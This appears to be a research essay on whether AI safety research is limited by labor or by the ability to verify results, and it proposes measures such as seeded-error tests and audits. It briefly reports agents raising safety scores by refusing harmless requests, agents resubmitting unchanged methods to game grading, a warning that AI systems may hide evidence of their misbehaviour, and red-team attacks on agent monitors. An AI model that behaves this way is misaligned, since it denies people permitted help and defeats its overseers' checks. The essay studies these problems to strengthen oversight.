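For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures, spending up to eight hours on each idea. Chen and colleagues then implemented and scored the ideas. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours (95% interval 1.9 to 10.9). For a team of five agents, that is about 32 agent-hours, or $128 at roughly $4 per agent-hour, not counting the training chips. The researchers were paid $150 an hour, so one idea could cost $1,200.

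The price difference is real, but the contest was uneven. The researchers couldn't see a score and revise, while the agents tried about 150 methods per failure and kept the best. Even if human and agent ideas were equally good on average and equally varied, the agents would have had about a 77% chance of winning on all seven failures, given 30 human ideas and the actual numbers of agent attempts. The scoring was also hard on anyone working without seeing scores, because it used a geometric mean, which gave a method zero overall if even one benchmark did not improve. On three of the seven failures, no human idea that preserved the model's general abilities scored above zero.

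Anthropic highlights that agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and people closed 20%. The 85% is the average for the best method from each of several runs, while the 20% is the average of six single attempts. When Anthropic compares the agents' best result with the people's best, it puts the agents' advantage at 20%. The two winning ideas on deception shared a core mechanism, which was to train the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives without pressure. Much of what the agents added was probably refinement, which cheap labor and instant grading make possible.

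Chen and colleagues also tested whether human ideas helped the agents. The 30 runs that started from a human idea did about as well as the 30 that chose their own. On jailbreaks, giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either, because within about 20 attempts they had drifted back toward the same family of methods. For tasks like these, a few hours of expert advice seems to add almost nothing once agents can read the literature and get a score. The researchers who choose and build the benchmarks may add much more.

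### What longer runs show

In two further experiments, Chen and colleagues ran twelve agents for a week on larger open models, one with 32 billion parameters and the other with 72 billion. A single score covered ten kinds of failure. They report the best score at several points, which is enough to estimate how it changes with agent hours.

| Period of the run | Response, 32-billion model | Response, 72-billion model |
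|---|---|---|
| 2 hours to 1 day | 0.17 | 0.63 |
| 1 day to 3 days | 0.06 | 0.59 |
| 3 days to 7 days | 0.20 | 0 |

Most of these responses are low, and on the larger model the last 112 attempts produced nothing better. A program and AI judges scored every attempt within the run, so a queue for human reviewers can't explain the low responses. It is more likely that good ideas run out, or that a small training budget limits how much improvement is possible. A low response in conceptual alignment research would therefore have to be compared with auto-graded research of similar difficulty before it could be attributed to verification. The estimates are also rough, because compute grew along with the hours (every agent had eight chips of its own) and because one team working for a week is different from seven teams working for a day.

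On the 32-billion-parameter model, the best method to pass every check scored 21.6. Another method scored 48.0, partly by refusing harmless requests, and an automatic check rejected it. Of the 73 rejected methods, 69 had this fault. Without that check, the same agent hours would have seemed to produce more than twice as much. The designers added the check because they expected this fault, and they could not have done so for a fault nobody had anticipated.

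The evidence closest to the missing curve comes from a small follow-up. For deception and prompt injection (hiding instructions in the data a model reads), Chen and colleagues took methods from the bottom, middle and top of the agents' rankings and ran each through Petri, an automated auditing tool on which lower scores are safer.

| Method's place in the ranking | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
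| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Going from the bottom to the middle made the models much safer, but going from the middle to the top made almost no difference. A verification limit would produce this pattern, because agents would keep raising the benchmark score after it had stopped tracking behavior in the audit. Chen and colleagues suggest that the small models may instead have been about as safe as they could get, or that the gains may have continued too slowly to detect with four methods per failure. They leave the question open, and two failures are too few to settle it.

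Training against a single benchmark gave a clearer warning. One team of agents closed 71% of the gap on the only prompt-injection test it could see. Its method did nearly as well on one unseen test, but closed just 2% of the gap on another and made the model worse on a third. In a bigger trial on jailbreaks, three teams each raised their score on their own benchmark but produced no average improvement on the ones they hadn't seen. More labor raised the score on the visible benchmark in every case, but whether it made the model safer depended on which tests people had chosen.

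### Who graded the methods

Depending on the benchmark, a rule, an AI judge or a graded transcript produced the score for the agents' methods, and no human expert judged the methods one by one. Before admitting each benchmark, humans read roughly 25 examples and 25 model responses from it, and confirmed that its labels were right and that it brought out the intended behavior.

After that, AI systems from one family filled most of the roles. Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the methods and checked the code for rule-breaking, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran the Petri conversations and scored them. Claude Opus 4.8 later scanned 1,601 attempts and found cheating in 39, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. None of the confirmed cases became a reported result. But if these models share a blind spot, a method that exploits it could pass every stage and also go undetected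 in the later scan.

The check on general abilities was looser than the phrase "preserving capability" suggests. It rejected a method only if a test score fell by more than chance could explain, which meant roughly 11 to 13 points at these sample sizes. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten winning methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them.

The study's most striking result has a similar weakness. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, and closed 65% of the safety gap in about 60 hours. Anthropic's full alignment training closed 72% in the released model. Unlike the April study, this result shows that agent labor can improve a production-grade model, which strengthens the labor view. But the study measured success with Petri, which the agent was also optimizing for. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the gains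 would survive further training on other tasks.

The study is good evidence that labor was a bottleneck in fixing failures that already have benchmarks. Chen and colleagues describe this bottleneck as a slow loop in which a person proposes a fix, runs it and checks that it generalizes. For failures that have no benchmark because they are new, rare or too subtle, the agents would have had no score to improve.

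### How much labor and compute the field has

Safety research used about 6% of Anthropic's R&D compute in one week of July 2026 and made up about 12% of the company's AI-driven R&D. Both shares are small, as labor scarcity in its broad form would predict. Doubling the compute share would take only about 6% away from everything else, so the company could try it with little loss to other work. But the size of the share doesn't show how much an increase would achieve. Managers might keep it small because they neglect safety, because they have found that more compute doesn't help, or because much safety work uses small models and short tests. That week may also not be typical, and the figures depend on what the company counts as safety.

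The 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday in OpenAI's research organization measure running time, so an agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds a full workday. If each agent day were worth a human day, labor would have grown to 4.1 times its former level. A response of 0.93 would then raise validated output to about 3.7 times its former level, while a response of 0.14 would raise it to 1.2 times. OpenAI publishes no count of validated results to compare with these figures. It does report that experiments per researcher reached a record in August 2026, but it adds that its available compute had also grown significantly, and a test of labor's effect has to exclude that change.

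Anthropic's March 2026 poll has the opposite problem because it measures output but not labor. The median estimate among 130 research staff was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic believes the true figure was somewhat lower. These estimates cover how much staff produced, which may differ from how much of it later held up.

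Headcounts have become harder to interpret as well. The 300 alignment researchers Aschenbrenner counted in 2023 can't be compared directly with the 2,000 to 2,500 fellows expected in 2026, because fellows stay for a limited time. If each worked for three months, they would contribute 500 to 625 full-time years of work. Many are also beginners. Teams of equal size can also use very different amounts of AI labor. At OpenAI, the median researcher now uses more than $600 of AI a day at public prices, and the top tenth use more than $7,000.

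Funding totals have the same problem. At the August study's rates, $150 buys one hour of an experienced researcher's time or more than 37 hours of an agent's. At the April study's rate of $22 an hour, which includes the cost of training models, it buys about 7 agent hours. The whole April run cost as much as 120 hours of researcher time at $150 an hour, slightly more than two people would work in seven eight-hour days. So the same grant could add very little labor or a lot, depending on whether the recipient hires people or runs agents. Chan and colleagues suggest tracking the capital share of AI research spending, which would at least show when money moves between people and agents.

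### Scarce researchers or scarce evaluators

Hiring data may not distinguish a labor shortage from a verification limit. A shortage of researchers should produce high pay and long-standing vacancies, but some of the same signs would appear if the field had plenty of researchers and too few people able to judge them.

The clearest case is the rejection rate of fellowship programs. Suppose 1,000 people apply to a program with 40 mentors who can each supervise two fellows. The program has 80 places, so it rejects 92% of applicants. If another 1,000 equally good people apply, it rejects 96%. The rate rises because applications doubled while the number of mentors stayed at 40, though it might look like evidence that the field has all the labor it needs or that standards have risen. The program would need more mentors, not more beginners, to raise output. This matches the shortage of senior supervisors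 that hiring managers described to MATS Research.

Vacancies are ambiguous for a related reason. A post that stays open for a year may have attracted no qualified candidates, 300 applications that nobody senior has had time to read, or several strong candidates on whom the interviewers couldn't agree. An organization could find out by recording how many applicants reached a full assessment and having two panels assess some of them independently. If few applicants reach a full assessment, the organization is short of assessors' time. If the panels often disagree even after long interviews, it has trouble judging candidates accurately, much as the NeurIPS committees did with papers.

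Competition from capabilities work distorts pay, but the August study does give a price for one kind of labor. A recruiting firm found 28 people willing to work for $150 an hour who had each worked in technical AI safety for at least a year and written a paper on one of the failures in question. So experienced researchers were available, at least for a day's work. A second expert also had to review each idea for soundness and approve it, request changes or reject it.

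Grant assessment has the same two-stage structure. A funder might have enough money for 100 projects and two assessors who can each evaluate 100 proposals a year. If 400 proposals arrive and a quarter of them are good, the assessors will read half and find about 50 worth funding, leaving half the money unspent and about 50 good proposals unread. Adding two more assessors could double research output, while a larger budget would not increase it.

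That calculation assumes the assessors can recognize a good proposal. To test this, the funder could also support a few proposals drawn at random from those the assessors had rejected. Two years later, outside experts would judge all the results without knowing which proposals had been rejected. If the projects the assessors had approved did much better, more assessors would be a sound investment. If they did no better, either the assessors couldn't pick good research in advance or the experts couldn't recognize it afterward. Planting known flaws in the finished work and checking whether the experts caught them would help show which.

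## Which signals companies and outside evaluators could track

A few AI companies hold most of the data that would distinguish a labor shortage from a verification limit. Conferences keep records of their reviews, and anyone can read public code, but outsiders can't see how long a company's researchers spend checking agents' work or how many errors turn up afterward. A useful signal therefore has to distinguish the two explanations and be something companies are willing to collect in a form outsiders can trust.

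Chan and colleagues rated how feasible their proposed measures are and how sensitive the results would be for a company or its staff. The table's third column gives those ratings, with a note where their measure differs from the signal. The other entries are judgments based on the evidence for each signal. The last column applies to an observer who has only that signal.

| Signal | Data, and who holds them | Feasibility / sensitivity (Chan and colleagues) | Cost | Delay | Ease of manipulation | Separates the explanations |
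|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of staff time spent reviewing | Time logs; company | Moderate / low to moderate | Moderate | Weeks | Easy: redefine "review" | Weakly |
| How often people intervene | Agent transcripts; company | Not rated | Low | Weeks | Easy: check less | Weakly |
| Self-reported speedup, by team | Staff surveys; company | High / low | Low | Weeks | Easy: encourage high answers | Weakly |
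| Acceptance of AI-written papers | Submissions and verdicts; conferences | Not rated | Low | Months | Easy: choose what to submit | Weakly |
| Disagreement between committees, by topic | Duplicate reviews; conferences | Not rated | High | Months | Hard | Moderately |
| Independent replication | Papers, code and data; authors, partly public | Not rated | Moderate to high | Months to years | Moderate: withhold files | Moderately |
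| Errors found later, by level of review | Review and defect logs; company | Low to moderate / moderate to high | High | Six months or more | Moderate: stop looking | Moderately |
| Seeded-error tests | Planted flaws and verdicts; company or evaluator | Low to moderate / low to moderate (for planted sabotage) | Moderate | Weeks | Hard if outsiders plant the flaws | Strongly |
| Speedup gap between auto-graded and judgment-graded tasks | Timed tasks; company or evaluator | Moderate / low to moderate (for trials comparing people, AI and mixed teams) | High | Months | Moderate: choose the tasks | Moderately |
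| Response of validated output to added labor | Staff, agent, compute and output records; company | Moderate to high / high (for compute records) | High | A year or more | Moderate: count weak results | Strongly, if compute stays fixed |

The signals that are easiest to collect are mostly the worst at distinguishing the explanations. Seeded-error tests may be an exception, because a small one could take less work than the feasibility rating suggests. METR published the results of two similar exercises in 2026. In the first, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its agents. Later, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. They tested automated monitoring, not human review of research, but they show that companies will let outsiders probe their checks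 and that three to six person-weeks can be enough to learn something.

### What companies publish now

Anthropic introduced its R&D Automation Index in September 2026. The index uses a scale from the research organization Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes AL3 as AI doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, AI "leads", completing most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic rated its work from Slack messages and other internal records, mostly using its own models. In August, 26% of the work was at AL4, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or AL4, and none was at AL5.

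The index depends heavily on where the raters draw the line between AL3 and AL4. At least 64% of the work was at AL3, so moving one in ten of those tasks up a level would raise the index by about 6 points. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work. People could rate a random sample of tasks without seeing the models' ratings, and Anthropic could publish how often the two sets of ratings agreed.

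Better ratings still wouldn't separate labor scarcity from verification limits. Bodkin and colleagues point out that at AL4 a person has to approve the result but doesn't have to understand it. The company-wide figure also hides differences between teams. If safety research makes up 10% of the work, the index would be 26% whether Claude led none of the safety research and 29% of everything else, or 60% of the safety research and 22% of everything else.

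Anthropic's monitoring figures come closer to measuring human review. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automated system reads transcripts of their work afterward and flags roughly 100,000 a week for more automated review. About 50 of the highest-priority cases go to a person each week. Business Today reports that the system flags one to two transcripts per thousand, which implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. A person therefore sees about one in every 1 to 2 million transcripts through this system. But the system looks for misbehavior, so these figures don't show how often people check whether an agent's research is right.

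OpenAI mainly measured activity in its September report: spending on agents, agent hours, experiments, and how often agents succeeded. Again using a scheme from Epoch AI, it also sorted the text agents produced into six phases of research: deciding what to do, designing, building, running, analyzing and communicating. Every category grew between January and August, but high-level planning remained a very small share of the total. Researchers posted fewer requests in one of the main technical-support channels, and one team stopped holding office hours for people having trouble with experiments. This is decent evidence that agents have eased a shortage of engineering help, which is one kind of labor.

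OpenAI's success rates cover only tasks whose outcome its classifier could determine. They probably exclude work graded by judgment more often than work graded automatically, since a log is more likely to show that a test passed than that an interpretation was sound. OpenAI could publish the share of sessions it excluded in each phase, which would show where results are hardest to confirm. For example, outcomes might be uncertain in 10% of building sessions and 60% of analysis sessions.

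Most seriously, neither company reports its automation or success figures separately for safety and capabilities teams. Anthropic reports the share of compute it gives to safety, but compute is an input, and the company notes that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on computing power. Neither company publishes hours of human review, errors found after approval, or any measure of reviewers' accuracy.

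Breaking down the existing figures by team should be easy, since the companies presumably know who ran each session. Small teams could be a problem because OpenAI left out data points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users, and the same rule might exclude an alignment team entirely unless the company pooled several months of data. Both companies have reason to make the effort. OpenAI has said that AI companies should have to publicly track their progress toward self-improving AI, and Anthropic wants other companies to publish figures comparable to its own.

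### Why self-reports are weak

Surveys could supply the missing comparison within weeks, but people are poor judges of how much time AI saves them. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers took about 20% longer with AI tools but believed afterward that the tools had cut their time by about 20%. Their estimate corresponds to a speedup of about 1.25, when the true figure was about 0.83.

Anthropic's polls have produced much larger estimates. In March 2026, the median estimate was a fourfold gain in output. By October, staff who used the company's most capable internal model put the gain at around twelvefold on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* If that average is a mean, a few very high answers could account for much of it. For example, if ten people answer 3 and one answers 100, the mean is about 12.

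Infobae reports that METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence because staff had answered with little effort and individual gains don't translate into the same acceleration for the whole company. From benchmark scores, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The two numbers could be consistent. If AI made people 12 times as fast on 52% of their work and no faster on the rest, their overall speedup would be 1.9. This calculation is only an illustration, since staff were already using AI before October 2025 and benchmark progress depends on more than labor.

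Bias in reported speedups distorts a comparison between teams if some exaggerate more than others, and they probably do. On auto-graded tasks, failing tests quickly correct people's impressions, while a researcher with a persuasive but faulty analysis may never discover the error. Suppose the true speedups are 4 on auto-graded tasks and 1.5 on judgment-graded ones, a ratio of 2.7. If people overestimate the first by 10% and double the second, they report 4.4 and 3, and the ratio shrinks to 1.5. A survey would then make verification look like less of a problem than it is.

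A company could correct for this by timing a random sample of the tasks people rated, though it may struggle to find staff willing to work without AI. Survey answers are more trustworthy when the questions are about something recent and specific, such as whether the respondent is waiting for a reviewer today.

### Evidence from outside the companies

Public code and papers are the easiest evidence to get, and companies cannot redact them. Chan and colleagues suggest that outsiders could also use public sources to estimate how many researchers a company has and how it divides its compute. But companies do much of their research with models that nobody outside can use. The scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule out the view that progress made one jump and otherwise kept its old pace. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who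 looked only at released models could argue for that view.

Outside evaluators can also set their own tasks. METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days before its release and tested it on five tasks. One was a version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, which a program can score. Another used a dataset of rated conceptual arguments. METR could therefore compare the same model, in a similar setup, on an auto-graded task and on one that depends on human judgment.

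Neither task measures how much time a researcher saves, so the results can't be used to calculate a speedup gap. To measure that gap, METR would have to give people both kinds of task, as its pilot with the training script already does for the auto-graded kind. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summary, although METR approved the final text. Evaluators have to keep building new tasks too, because Kinniment and colleagues warn that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

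### Confidential reports and audits

Companies could give a government some figures that are too sensitive to publish. Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reporting, possibly as industry-wide totals, and name four promising candidates: AI's role in high-stakes decisions, attempts by AI systems to subvert research, the distribution of compute, and the share of R&D spending that goes to compute. These would help a government track automation and its risks, but would do little to distinguish a labor shortage from verification limits. Adding error rates at each level of review, broken down by team, would help more with that distinction. Companies might understate their automation if they expect the government to intervene, so an independent party would need to check the reports.

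An auditor can compare a company's claims with its internal evidence. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave METR a private version of its August risk report and a large amount of other unpublished data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated R&D. Organizations that agree about the present risk can therefore still disagree about whether a threshold has been crossed, and a published index wouldn't settle that disagreement.

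### Evaluators inside companies

CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that in October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR researchers company hardware, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. METR can publish its findings without approval. Anthropic can require it to remove information only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can then say publicly whether it thought the removal was justified.

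Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes a three-tier system for Anthropic's outside evaluators, in which METR is so far the only one in the top tier. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without permission. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that OpenAI has promised a similar approach.

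The most detailed result of deep access so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The work began well before the new arrangement and is separate from it, according to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks interviewing staff and examining scores for unreleased models. It estimated a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times for the acceleration in capabilities progress and attributed around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI.

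METR also saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the next twelve months. But it changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment and had no confidence in this conclusion. A lack of bottlenecks in capabilities research would make the comparison with alignment more urgent, but it wouldn't show what limits alignment research.

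Anthropic was able to redact that assessment heavily because it had the right to remove any non-public information. The six embedded researchers have better terms, because Anthropic can remove only certain categories of information from their work. Most of the signals that would separate the two explanations fall outside those categories. For example, publishing the share of planted flaws that reviewers find would not disclose anything about a model's architecture or customers.

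Six independent researchers may be too few to assess the risks at Anthropic. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that they will spend most of their time trying to keep up with the volume of internal material. He is right if their job is to find every serious problem. If one output in 10,000 contains a dangerous flaw, a random sample of 200 has only about a 2% chance of including a flawed one.

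But a sample of 200 is large enough to estimate how often ordinary errors get past review. If 20% of accepted outputs contain an error that the evaluators can recognize, their estimate would usually be within about 6 percentage points of the true rate, whether the company had produced ten thousand outputs or a million. At two hours per output, six people could check the sample in less than two weeks.

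### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing whether people understand the research they approve. In a comprehension audit, an independent auditor picks a contribution, such as a finished experiment or a change to how the company trains a model, and asks the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. The meeting resembles a thesis defense. Nobody has to know everything, but each key aspect needs someone on the team who understands it.

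The team needs to thoroughly understand the contribution's design, how the implementation behaves, and the process that produced it. Good familiarity with the findings and their analysis is enough. Contributors don't have to explain the root causes of a model's behavior better than the rest of the field can.

A team that fails an audit must pause work on the contribution, and any release that depends on it, until it fixes the problem. The team can appeal. A unit that keeps failing loses its authority to release anything and must roll back affected releases. Bodkin and colleagues contrast these consequences with the metrics that Anthropic and OpenAI publish, for which neither company has proposed a level that would trigger limits.

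Auditors can check a random sample of contributions to reduce the work. If they pick 5%, a team that makes 20 contributions a year has a 64% chance of at least one audit that year. Bodkin and colleagues expect the chance of being audited to make staff more careful from the start, and cite an experiment in which people who felt accountable for a decision verified automated advice more thoroughly.

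Comprehension audits could also help show why someone missed an error, which a defect log doesn't. If contributors can't explain an experiment, they probably never examined it closely, and more time or a firmer rule might help. If they explain it well but missed a planted flaw, inaccurate checking is the more likely problem.

However, people can understand an experiment and still be wrong about it, and a whole team can share a mistaken assumption about what its results show. Staff who know an audit is coming could have an AI system coach them. The auditors also have to be expert enough to recognize a bad explanation, so they would come from the same small group of senior people who are already short of time.

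The proposal doesn't require contributors to explain the root causes of a model's behavior, which may be what alignment research most needs to understand. Whether a model is scheming, for example, is largely a question about those causes. The exemption is reasonable because nobody can yet explain them fully, but it makes a pass less informative for an alignment team than for a team that maintains training software. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published assurance scheme for frontier AI that requires evidence of understanding before work continues, so no one has pass rates to compare yet.

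### Gaming, privacy and trade secrets

Companies can make their figures harder to game by reporting them in pairs, such as backlog with time per review, or errors found with hours spent looking. They should define each figure before they start measuring. Evaluators should choose which outputs to examine only after the work is finished, so that nobody can take extra care with the ones that will be examined.

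AI agents could also distort the data. METR has warned that AI systems may cover up evidence of their own misbehavior, and recommends treating the tools that record their actions as critical to security. Several of the signals depend on these records, so companies should store them where agents can't edit them.

A company could ask researchers at random moments whether they are reviewing, steering, debugging, waiting or doing something else, instead of using software that watches their screens, which they may resent. If 40 researchers each answer five times a day for ten working days, they will give 2,000 answers. If they actually spent 25% of their time reviewing, the estimate would usually be off by no more than about 2 percentage points, or somewhat more because answers from the same person tend to be alike. An outside contractor could keep the individual answers and give managers only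 the totals for groups of at least ten people.

Trade secrecy is harder to deal with. McCandlish defends the redactions in METR's assessment by arguing that explaining exactly what drives Anthropic's speedup would be commercially damaging and would show other developers how to achieve it. That argument is serious for training methods but much weaker for ratios and error rates. A company could disclose that auto-graded tasks had sped up five times as much as judgment-graded ones without revealing whether the speedups were 10x and 2x or 5x and 1x.

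Industry-wide totals don't fully protect companies' confidential data. If three companies report their compute to a government that publishes the sum, each can subtract its own figure to learn its two rivals' combined compute. Publishing only the change since the previous year, rounded to the nearest 10%, would reveal less.

### A first set of measures

Four measures would cover most of what is missing without requiring companies to publish their methods. The selection is a judgment call that favors measures companies could start within a few months.

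| Measure | Who collects it | How often | What to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded-error test on alignment and capabilities outputs, with short and long reviews | Outside evaluators plant the flaws; company researchers review | Every six months | Share of flaws found and rate of false alarms, by field and review length |
| Second review of a random sample of outputs accepted six months earlier | Evaluators draw the sample; people who weren't involved the first time review it | Every three months | Errors found, by field and level of the original review |
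| Time spent reviewing, steering, debugging and waiting | Outside contractor, using random questions | Two weeks in every quarter | Median shares for safety and capabilities teams |
| Existing automation and success figures, divided by team and research phase | Company | With each regular disclosure | The divided figures and the share of sessions with uncertain outcomes |

Timed experiments on matched tasks would also be valuable, but they cost more and depend on recruiting skilled people, so a nonprofit evaluator might run one a year. Measuring how output responds to labor takes even longer. A company that plans to give its alignment team many more agents could at least record the team's validated output and compute use for a few months beforehand as a baseline.

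Seeded-error tests would probably be the most expensive of the four. Suppose evaluators take 50 outputs in each field and plant a flaw in 40 of them. One reviewer spends two hours on each output and another spends eight. The reviews take 1,000 hours every six months, about the working time of one full-time researcher. At $150 an hour, the rate for people with AI safety experience in Anthropic's August study, they would cost $150,000, not counting the work of preparing convincing flaws. A large AI company could easily afford that, but the tests would take a lot of time from people who could be reviewing real research.

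With 40 flaws in each group, the measured detection rates could be off by about 15 points, so one round would reveal only large differences. Pooling four rounds would reduce the margin to about 8 points if reviewers and models stayed much the same, which they may not.

The company and the evaluators should agree before the first round on how they would respond to each result. If eight-hour reviews find many more flaws than two-hour reviews in both fields, the company should hire more reviewers or free up time for existing ones. If the longer reviews help with capabilities outputs but barely help with alignment outputs, the company should try specialists and different checking methods on the alignment outputs before assigning more agents to produce them.
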